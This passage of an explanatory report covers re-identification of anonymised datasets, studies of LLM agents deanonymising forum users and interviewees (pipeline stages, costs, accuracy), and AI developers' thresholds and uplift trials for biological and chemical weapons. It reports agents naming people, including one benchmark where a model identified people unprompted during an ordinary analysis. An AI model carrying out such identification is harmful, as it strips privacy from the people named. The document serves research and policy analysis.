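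The percentages in the table come from simulations that took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix data. For a more realistic test, Narayanan and Shmatikov used public ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), but its terms of service limited them to a few dozen users. They matched two of these users to Netflix records. For those two, the best-matching record was 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up, while the gap for nearly all the other users was at most 2. Nobody confirmed the two identities, though gaps of that size are hard to explain by chance. From one of the matched records, the researchers drew conclusions about the user's politics and religion that they couldn't have drawn from the public ratings.

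### Places and times

Records of people's movements are just as distinctive. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) describes an earlier study by de Montjoye and other colleagues of the phone location records of 1.5 million people. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. An attacker might get such points from social media posts or by watching somebody make a call. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, a 2025 study of Japanese location data, one point singled out about 13% of people and two points about 97%.

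Khaled El Emam, a specialist in de-identifying health data, objected that such figures came from small datasets. He estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested his method on the phone records of a million people. Starting from a sample of 200,000, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, but the true figure was about 70%. The method assumed that everyone who wasn't unique matched exactly one other person, which gives the lowest possible estimate of how many people are unique.

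Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. The exact figure is uncertain because their mathematical lower bound is only 22%, but with five points the lower bound rises to 87%. Like the 99.98% for Massachusetts, these percentages measure uniqueness. They indicate how little an attacker would have to learn about a person to single them out, but not how often anyone learns it.

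### Hiding people in groups

Given Golle's figures for birth dates, an obvious defence is to publish less precise data. k-anonymity turns this into a rule. The publisher decides which columns an attacker could know from elsewhere (the quasi-identifiers), then blurs or removes values until every combination in those columns appears in at least k records. If k is five, somebody who knows a patient's ZIP code, sex and year of birth will find at least five matching rows and can't tell which is the patient's.

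An attacker may be able to learn a patient's diagnosis without knowing which of five matching records is the patient's. If all five records list the same diagnosis, anyone who knows that the patient is in the table learns it. If the diagnoses differ, the attacker may be able to rule some of them out using other knowledge about the patient.

Outside information can also come from another anonymised table. The 2008 paper *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* considers two hospitals that treat some of the same people and publish data independently. Suppose a woman visits both hospitals about the same condition. Her group of five in one table has asthma, diabetes, flu, migraine and a fracture, and her group in the other has anaemia, diabetes, gout, hepatitis and an ulcer. Someone who knows about both visits can conclude that she has diabetes, because it is the only condition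 in both groups, even though each table properly hides her among five patients. Neither hospital could have noticed the problem without knowing what the other had published.

The publisher also has to guess correctly which columns an attacker could know. That may be feasible for a table with a postcode and a birth date, but in the Netflix data, a subscriber could have mentioned any of the films to a colleague. Blurring thousands of columns until every row matched several others would leave little useful data. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, used LinkedIn to re-identify three students in a k-anonymised dataset from the online course provider EdX, and found thousands more who were potentially vulnerable. Cohen also proved that many methods of this kind are open to attack even if the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier.

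Like the legal test, k-anonymity depends on an assumption about what other people know, and that assumption can become false after publication. Differential privacy, a later approach, doesn't need this assumption.

### The case for de-identification

Defenders of de-identification replied that the famous attacks had mostly hit badly protected data. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks in which someone had re-identified people. The attackers succeeded with about 26% of records on average, but many of the datasets were small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5% to 48%. The publisher had followed a recognised de-identification standard in only two of the 14 cases. One of those two involved British census records, and the researchers confirmed only a few matches.

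The other was a test of HIPAA's list-based rule, Safe Harbor, which requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including all dates more precise than a year and, in most cases, the last two digits of the ZIP code. According to Barth-Jones, a US government office had a team of statisticians try to re-identify people in about 15,000 hospital records that met the rule. The team used an expensive commercial database rather than a cheap voter list, and the hospital system checked the suspected matches. Two were correct, or 0.013% of the records. Barth-Jones also says that under the same rule, the details left in Weld's record would have matched more than 7,000 other people.

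When Sweeney's genome study appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* similarly called the work important but not an indictment of de-identification. This is a convincing reply to demographic matching, because the genome volunteers had published full birth dates and ZIP codes, which Safe Harbor would have removed.

The reply is weaker for richer data. El Emam and colleagues note that the Netflix dataset would have failed Safe Harbor because it contained dates. Removing the dates would have met that objection but left most of the problem, because Narayanan and Shmatikov could single out 84% of subscribers without any dates if they knew enough of the less popular films a subscriber had rated.

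There was also very little evidence about properly protected data. The 0.013% figure comes from one experiment on Hispanic patients in one hospital system, and El Emam and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to judge how well de-identification works. Unpublished attacks could have shifted the average in either direction, since failed attacks are less interesting to publish and malicious attackers have no reason to publish successful ones. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text data for health research?*, a later review, still relies on El Emam and colleagues' count of six attacks on health data. El Emam and his colleagues all did paid consulting on de-identification, which gave them a commercial interest in the subject. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added that El Emam had founded the company Privacy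 Analytics, which the original statement of interests had left out.

### What an attack used to cost

Most of the work in a linkage attack was finding outside data, converting it into a form a program could compare, and checking the results, while computing power was rarely the obstacle.

Sweeney paid $20 for a whole city's voter list, but Barth-Jones cites a study of voter lists across the United States in which the cost ranged from nothing to $17,000 per person re-identified. Confirming a match could take longer than finding it. To be sure, from the voter list alone, that a matching record was Weld's, an attacker would have had to rule out every unregistered man of his age in a ZIP code of about 35,000 people.

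The attacks also took skill. Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design a score, choose its settings by trial and error, and work out when to reject a match. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks that El Emam and colleagues reviewed. Once somebody had written a matching program, running it on another 100,000 rows took almost no extra effort, but each new kind of data needed fresh work. IMDb and Netflix data was unusually easy to compare because both sites recorded films, ratings and dates. Even so, some IMDb users had left comments without a rating, and others had rated films long after watching them.

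The effort an attack required mattered legally because of the limit set in *Breyer*. A data holder could admit that an expert might re-identify somebody and still argue that nobody was reasonably likely to go to the trouble. Barth-Jones argued much the same about data that met the HIPAA rules. In his view, attacking such data took "serious computer and mathematical skills" and rarely yielded a certain match.

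The effort needed to identify someone also protected people who wrote online under false names. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, explain that earlier attacks needed either structured data or many hours of work by skilled investigators, who reserved that effort for valuable targets. A forum post has no columns to match, so somebody had to read it and work out what it revealed.

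## Linkage attacks run by language models

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do that reading. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine LLMs comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as each user's age, income and location. In one example, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers use there. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, judged against labels that took the researchers roughly 112 hours to prepare. The researchers estimate that the models worked 240 times faster than people, at a hundredth of the cost. Anonymisation software didn't stop the models, because it left in clues such as regional slang.

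That study ended with facts about the authors and didn't try to name them. Lermen and colleagues took the remaining step in February 2026.

### Precision and recall

An attacker who tries to identify many people at once will name some correctly, name others wrongly and give up on the rest. Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of findable people whom the attacker names correctly. If 100 users are findable and the attacker names 50 of them, 45 correctly, precision is 90% and recall is 45%.

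An attacker can usually raise precision by answering only when the evidence is strong, but this lowers recall, so researchers often report recall at a fixed precision. Precision also matters legally, because the EDPB wants assessors to check whether a technique's answers are precise and reliable enough for someone to single the person out and treat them differently.

### An agent with a search engine

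Lermen and colleagues began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. An LLM summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles, web addresses and anything else that would lead a search straight to the person. The researchers then gave each summary to an agent that could search the web and asked the agent to identify the user.

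The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, for a precision of 90%. It gave no name for nearly all the others. Running it cost between $1 and $4 per profile. It did less well on two small groups of Reddit users, naming 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. Many in the second group had written only about generic software topics, without mentioning an employer or project.

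These users had all revealed their identities somewhere. To test people who hadn't, the researchers used interviews about using AI at work, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had published in December 2025 with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had already linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to particular publications, for less than $0.50 and in about four minutes each. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11 and refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers had no answer key, so they compared transcripts with public profiles and judged 9 of the 11 names to be correct.

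Anthropic replied to Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent may well justify publishing the transcripts, but it doesn't make them anonymous.

The 67% recall for Hacker News is almost certainly too high for ordinary users. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't hiding, and the summaries still included employers, universities and the names of colleagues. Lermen and colleagues accept this but argue that a careful attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about ordinary users. Even if they are right, precision would fall because there would be fewer correct answers for the same number of errors. If the agent had correctly identified a quarter as many people and still made 25 mistakes, only about 69% of its names would have been right.

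### The four stages

It is hard to tell how much of the agent's success came from the model and how much from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a pipeline that searches a fixed pool of accounts for a match, so that they could measure what each stage contributed.

In the extract stage, an LLM reduces a user's posts to a short description of the person. The search stage converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and selects the accounts with the closest embeddings. In the reason stage, an LLM reads this shortlist and chooses one account or none. In two of the three experiments, a stronger model then checked the choice. The calibrate stage scores how likely each match is to be correct, so the attacker can discard doubtful matches. For this step, the Netflix attack measured how far the best match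 was ahead of the runner-up.

In the main test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix method to use 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
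| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With GPT-5.2 reasoning at high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning accounted for most of the improvement at high precision. Embeddings are good at producing a shortlist that contains the right person, but they often rank somebody else first.

The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which was built for film ratings rather than careers. A second test, on films, covered 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both the main film forum and at least one smaller one. It treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts. Both methods used film titles, ratings and dates that an LLM had extracted. At 99% precision, recall was 0% with the older method and 2.8% with the new one.

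The gain is small in absolute terms because there was so little to match. Even a good attacker is limited by how much a person has written, and almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the pipeline found 3% of those users but 48% of the users with ten or more films in common.

In a third test, the researchers split each Reddit user's history into two parts a year apart. The full pipeline rejoined about a third of the split histories at 99% precision, using stable details such as a person's city, profession and hobbies.

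### Larger pools and missing matches

In all these tests, the right account was in the pool. A real attacker often doesn't know whether the target has an account on the other site, and may have to search millions of candidates.

Recall falls surprisingly little as the pool of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. For the split Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues tested pools of up to 10,000 and extended the trend to a million, which gives a recall of about 35%. They describe this as a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error.

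Missing matches are the more serious problem. Let π be the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Let r be recall, let w be the share of matchable targets for whom the attacker picks the wrong account, and let f be the share of unmatchable targets for whom the attacker picks any account. Then

precision = πr / (πr + πw + (1 − π)f).

When π is small, nearly all targets have no match, so even a tiny f produces more wrong answers than right ones. Lermen and colleagues nevertheless report recall of at least 9% at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 has a match.

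Their data can't really support that figure. Among ten million targets, 1,000 would have a match, and the attacker would find 90 of them. For 90% precision, the attacker could make only ten wrong matches. The experiment included only 5,000 users without a match. Even if the attacker wrongly matched none of them, the true error rate could be as high as 0.06% (the usual 95% upper limit), which would mean about 6,000 wrong names alongside the 90 right ones. The researchers note that estimates become very variable when matches are rare.

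Matches are much more reliable when a larger share of targets have one. If one target in ten has a match, the same worst-case error rate gives only five or six false matches among users who have no match for every 90 correct ones. An attacker with reason to expect a match, for example because most people in a profession use the same site, can therefore trust the results far more than one who searches at random.

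### Later tests

Several groups have repeated parts of this work. The original had no known identities to check the answers against, so Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They gave the interviews to 15 configurations of recent models. The five best named 47–48% of the people correctly, taking between 41 and 258 seconds on average. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

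The models' confidence was also a fairly good indicator of whether they were right. For six of the configurations that could search the web, 89–97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. Using software to remove names and other standard identifiers didn't help much either. In a sample of 143 transcripts that at least one model had identified, 85% were still identified by at least one model after the removal.

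Given those 143 transcripts without any masking, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) named 42% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) named 95%. The gap overstates how much models improved over those fifteen months, because part of it comes from comparing a deliberately small model with a stronger one.

The results for real interviews are far lower. When Wen and Li ran agents on all 1,250 of Anthropic's transcripts, they confirmed 43 matches, or 3.4%, by checking that repeated runs kept identifying the same person. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53 in the same dataset, including cases where the agent narrowed the interviewee down to a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Both counts leave out people an agent may have found but nobody could confirm. Even so, 3–4% is probably a better guide to a mixed group of professionals than 48% or 67%, because the interviewees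 hadn't been chosen for having a large public presence.

Some people are much easier to identify than others. In the artificial interviews, the average configuration confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications are all online and together identify one person, whereas an actor shares a film credit with a large cast. People in anonymised court rulings also seem to be harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus in which even the best models of the time struggled to do it.

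Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether agents can replace the skill that structured attacks used to need. They gave agents plain instructions, 1,000 Netflix records and a few noisy ratings by one of the subscribers. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right subscriber 79% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the hand-built method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method scored at least 97%. More important than the gain in accuracy, nobody had to design a score or tune its settings.

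Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes identify people without being asked to. In an artificial benchmark where the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the data to the correct person in 16 of 20 cases. This makes the EDPB's warning about accidental identification look more practical, because a recipient with no interest in who the people are could give an agent two files, ask for a summary and get a name back.

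### Clinical notes

Hospitals often share patient records after removing the 18 identifiers on the HIPAA list. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested how much the remaining text reveals, using 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital. They trained a small language model on notes without identifiers to predict six facts about the patient, including sex, borough and type of insurance. They then listed the patients who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

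At best, the pick was right 0.34% of the time, about 37 times better than always guessing the most common value for each fact. An attacker who named one patient per note would still have no way to tell the few correct names from the rest. The test also assumes that the attacker has a database listing the same six facts for every patient. Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% to the urban population of the United States and warn that more than 800,000 people could be exposed, but the attacker would need such a database for that entire population.

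However, the model had only 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it couldn't search the web. A real attacker could use social media to narrow down the candidates. Notes can also contain identifying details that aren't on the HIPAA list. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) points out that the name of a specialist hospital, combined with a rare diagnosis and a date, can identify a child with cancer. The evidence so far shows that clinical text leaks information about patients, but there is much less evidence on how often an outsider with an agent could identify the patient in a note.

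### Time, cost and labour

Under *Breyer*, a means of identification doesn't count if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Suppose a company receives 10,000 pseudonymous forum profiles and wants to know who wrote them. Lermen and colleagues say their agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours, though they didn't time an investigator. The comparison below assumes an investigator spends two hours per profile at $50 an hour. For the agent, it uses the price from Lermen and colleagues and the four minutes that Li measured on interviews.

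| | Investigator | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price per profile | $100 | $1–$4 |
| Price for 10,000 profiles | $1,000,000 | $10,000–$40,000 |
| Time for 10,000 profiles | 20,000 hours | About 670 hours |

One investigator would need about 11 years, while a hundred copies of the agent running at once would need less than seven hours. Human work would still be expensive if each profile took much less than the assumed two hours. Staab and colleagues took about 13 minutes to label each profile. At that speed, labelling 10,000 profiles would cost about $108,000 and would yield only a few inferred facts about each author.

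What the company gets for its money depends on who the people are. At the Hacker News success rate, it would learn 6,700 names at a price of $1.50 to $6 each. At the 3.4% rate for real interviews, it would learn 340 names at $29 to $118 each. An investigator who succeeded every time would cost $100 per name, so the agent could save about 70% at its lowest price and nothing at its highest. (A real investigator would fail on most of those people too.)

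Checking the names may cost more than finding them. At 90% precision, the agent would produce about 7,400 names, about 740 of them wrong. Fifteen minutes of human checking per name would cost about $93,000, more than twice the agent's highest bill. A newspaper would have to pay for this checking, but an advertiser choosing whom to target could tolerate the errors.

The cost c(t) in the effort test has fallen from about $100 to a few dollars per attempt, which changes the legal result for any recipient whose limit B lies between those amounts. A newspaper investigating a minister would always have spent $100, so the minister was already identifiable. The change affects people whom nobody would have paid an investigator to find.

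A dataset can also count as personal data when the average success rate of re-identification is low. According to the EDPB, a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. If it mixes anonymous and personal data, the holder must treat all of it as personal data unless it handles the parts separately. Under that rule, 43 identifiable people among 1,250 are enough to bring the whole set of interviews under data protection law. A data holder should therefore look at the most exposed people, such as the professors, before relying on an average.

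### If anyone can hire the agent

The contextual approach depends on what each recipient could do with the data. This clearly mattered when one recipient employed statisticians and another didn't. But help that a recipient could easily hire already counts under the law, and for a few dollars a small shop can now hire much the same help as a data broker can. Arguably, most differences between recipients have therefore disappeared, and the contextual approach should nearly always give the same result as the simplified one, which ignores those differences.

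The argument is largely right about skill, since the agents in the Netflix test needed only plain instructions. Commercial providers can make their models refuse, and Wen and Li found that telling models to protect privacy cut average accuracy from 75% to 22% on the sample of 143. But a recipient who runs an open-weight model decides what instructions it gets, and two open-weight models were among the best at the task.

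The argument is weaker for information, because an agent can't match a record to a file it can't reach. The attacker in the clinical experiment needed a database of patients, which the hospital has but a stranger normally doesn't. In the artificial interviews, the models named the right person 91% of the time once that person had appeared in their search results, but even the best configuration found the right person in its search results for only 53% of the interviews. Lermen and colleagues therefore recommend that websites restrict access to data, for example by limiting bulk downloads, as the most effective measure they can take in the short term.

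This reply helps only where the matching information is private. Anyone can search the open web, and some of its content is already stored in the models. Three open-weight models named 15–28% of the people in the artificial interviews without any search. An assessor therefore has little reason to distinguish between recipients by ability when the text is about people with a public record, although recipients may still differ in how much a name is worth to them and in whether they obey the law. The distinction still makes sense for a hospital table that matches only the hospital's own files.

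It is unclear whether an AI agent could have helped Deloitte identify the people who wrote the comments in the SRB case. Deloitte had no access to the database that linked the codes to names, and an agent wouldn't have changed that. But the comments were free text, so even without the database, an agent might have identified a shareholder who had told the same story in a newspaper or on a forum.

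## Thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons

Whether data is identifiable depends on what the people holding it could do. AI developers' safety frameworks apply a similar test to a model's users. In biology and chemistry, the test is whether the model would help them make a weapon. A chatbot can supply knowledge but not materials or a laboratory, so how much it helps depends on how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing what to do.

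### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

A developer first works out how a model could contribute to a disaster. It then chooses a capability threshold, tests its models against it, and adds safeguards to any that reach it. OpenAI looks only at severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An internal committee recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

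OpenAI's ratings describe what a model can do, not how much risk remains after safeguards. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated High to the public if it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. A model rated Critical, the higher level, needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI's policy is to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

Test results are often inconclusive. A model that does badly on a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities as a feature many frameworks share. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and EU law, treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model could do in real use. A high score isn't conclusive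 either, because the automated tests only approximate the dangerous ability.

When the evidence is unclear, both companies have leaned towards caution. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a requirement that its staff make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A threshold applied this way can take effect well before anyone shows that a model has the ability it describes.

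### Who gets help, and with what

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used similar wording. It covered powerful models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent such use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

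Developers' own thresholds are more detailed. The table compares OpenAI's current published wording, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Threshold | Who gets help | How much help | Towards what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful", compared with the tools of 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
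| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly" helps them | Making or obtaining a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and using it |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add to the expected harm | Severe harm in scenarios that the company has chosen |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enables the expert, or does all the work | A highly dangerous novel threat, or production of a biological threat without human intervention |
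| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Developing and using a novel weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, or worse |

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons are both novice thresholds, but they are not quite equivalent, though people often treat them that way. A model that helped a science graduate create a known biological threat, but didn't help them use it, could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's definition also requires serious potential for catastrophic damage, which not every known threat has.

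Google DeepMind describes the actor by resources rather than education, and the two don't always go together. A rich group with no scientists may need very different kinds of help from a poor group with an excellent one. DeepMind's definition has the advantage of referring to expected harm, which the threshold is ultimately meant to limit. But applying it requires estimating how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt, as well as what the model can do.

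None of the novice thresholds includes a number for how much help is enough. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats OpenAI's High definition as the middle of three tiers and adds examples, such as information similar to what someone would get from talking to subject-matter experts. This example is clearer than the word "meaningful", but it describes the quality of the answers, not how many more novices would succeed because of them.

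OpenAI's Critical level is unusual because a model can reach it by doing the work itself rather than by helping a person do it. One of the level's two conditions is that the model, connected to suitable equipment, could complete the full process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. This leaves no actor whose skill an assessor could compare with and without the model, since it would hardly matter whether the person giving the instructions was a novice or an expert.

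### Anthropic's change to the expert threshold

Anthropic has changed its higher threshold several times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. By April 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) referred to "threat actors" in general and gave moderately resourced teams backed by experts as the example. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help such actors towards a weapon with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19.

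Version 3.3, of May 2026, replaced this wording with the definition in the table. The model must now be able to stand in for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from people who have recently finished PhDs at top universities. Using the model, the team could go all the way from design to deployment, which would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. ("Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.)

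Anthropic (2026) explains in its version history that it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic calls the change a clarification of what it had always intended. It believes its earlier arguments that particular models fell below the old threshold would also show that they fall below the new one.

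That may be true of those models, but the wording did change in substance. Anthropic raised the bar for help and lowered the bar for harm. A model that saves an expert team a year of work without replacing any of its experts might well have "significantly" helped the team under the old text, but it doesn't meet the new definition. A model that replaces the leading specialist, for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, meets the new definition but would have missed the old one, which required far greater damage. A past argument that relied on the harm being too small would therefore have to be made again.

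The new text still improves on "significantly help" in one respect. It refers to a specific obstacle, the shortage of a few hundred people, and an assessor can ask experts whether a model removes it.

OpenAI may change its wording too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework, most of which dates to 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The announcement covered monitoring, security and the training of models, and contained no new definitions for biology or chemistry. While preparing to release Astra, OpenAI was still using the existing Critical definition for cybersecurity. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. By then it had introduced new practices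 but had not announced any change to the novice or expert thresholds for weapons.

### Measuring uplift

The obvious way to find out whether a model helps is to let some people use it and compare them with others who can't. Let p₁ be the share of people who complete a task with the model, and p₀ the share who complete it with only the baseline tools. Then

uplift = p₁ − p₀.

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the model, so the groups should be alike in other ways. But one group can still end up with more capable people by chance, and this matters more in smaller trials.

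Suppose 60 people try a harmless laboratory task with a model and the internet, and 60 others try it with the internet alone. Eighteen people in the model group succeed (30%) and 12 in the other (20%), so the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/60 + 0.2 × 0.8/60), or about 0.079. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured uplift, or about −5 to +25 points. The model could have slightly reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it.

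This trial was too small to show whether the model provides uplift, so a newspaper report of "no significant uplift" might mislead readers into thinking the model is safe. The researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30%.

Researchers also report uplift as a ratio, p₁/p₀, which is 1.5 in this example. The choice between the ratio and the difference matters most when success is rare. A rise from 1% to 3% is only two percentage points, but it triples the number of successes, which is more relevant if many people will try. When success is common, the ratio can't get very large, and the difference is more informative.

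Neither measure is a threshold until someone chooses a value for it. A company that wanted to define "meaningful" precisely could, for example, require safeguards unless the top of the confidence interval was below a set number. A small trial produces a wide interval, so a developer that ran one would be more likely to have to add safeguards.

### Trials on paper

OpenAI ran an early study with 100 people and published it in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Fifty had PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. All the participants wrote answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers for accuracy on a ten-point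 scale.

On average, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than the experts without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than the students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, only a large difference would have been significant. The study is mainly of historical interest now, because GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, but later trials have kept its basic design.

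By 2025 the differences were much larger. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times the internet-only score. These percentages are marks for written plans, and a plan that scores 63% may still fail completely, so the result doesn't mean that two and a half times as many attacks would succeed.

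Models also did well on specialist exams by themselves. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly.

A larger study in 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the eight tests using the internet, and the novices with models beat them on three. On this evidence, it would be hard to argue that models give novices no meaningful help.

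### Trials in the laboratory

The results look different when people have to do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. They attempted five laboratory tasks that together represented the process of making a virus. The researchers compared how many people in each group completed the core sequence of tasks and how many completed each task.

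Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, with the biggest gap in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with an LLM and 55.3% without. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

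The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. If models of mid-2025 had turned most novices into competent virologists, far more than four people would have finished. The formula above, which is only approximate with so few successes, gives an interval of about −9 to +6 percentage points for the difference in completion rates. A rise of six points from a base of 6.6% would nearly double the number of people who finish. Detecting a doubling reliably would take roughly 320 people in each group, about four times the size of this trial.

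### Why the results disagree

Part of the explanation is that somebody who has read perfect instructions can still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. Laboratory workers learn much of the skill needed to avoid these mistakes through practice and never write it down, so a model has less of it to pass on. An exam can include questions about such problems, but each question already describes the problem, so answering it doesn't require noticing the problem in the first place.

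People also don't get all the help a model could give them. In the computer-based study, the models alone often did better than novices using them. A novice may ask the wrong question, distrust a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Tests of the model alone don't measure these mistakes, so they tend to overstate how much a novice benefits. This gap offers some protection, but it could close as people get used to working with AI or as agents take over more of the planning.

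The number of steps also matters. Suppose a process has five independent steps and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of finishing rises to about 17%. Twice as many people would succeed, but more than four in five would still fail, and a trial of ordinary size could easily miss the change. A written test would probably detect the improvement at each step easily.

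The laboratory trial could overstate or understate what real attackers could do. Its participants had a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build without attracting attention. But an attacker might be more determined than a volunteer, spend years instead of a summer, and have a better model. All the models in the trial are more than a year old, so its result can't establish what a novice could do with models from late 2026.

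Written trials are still useful for ruling out a risk, because people who can't produce a sound plan with a model's help are unlikely to carry one out. They are also far cheaper than laboratory trials. But when models do well in written trials, only a laboratory trial can show whether novices have become more dangerous.

### When the novice threshold stopped sorting models

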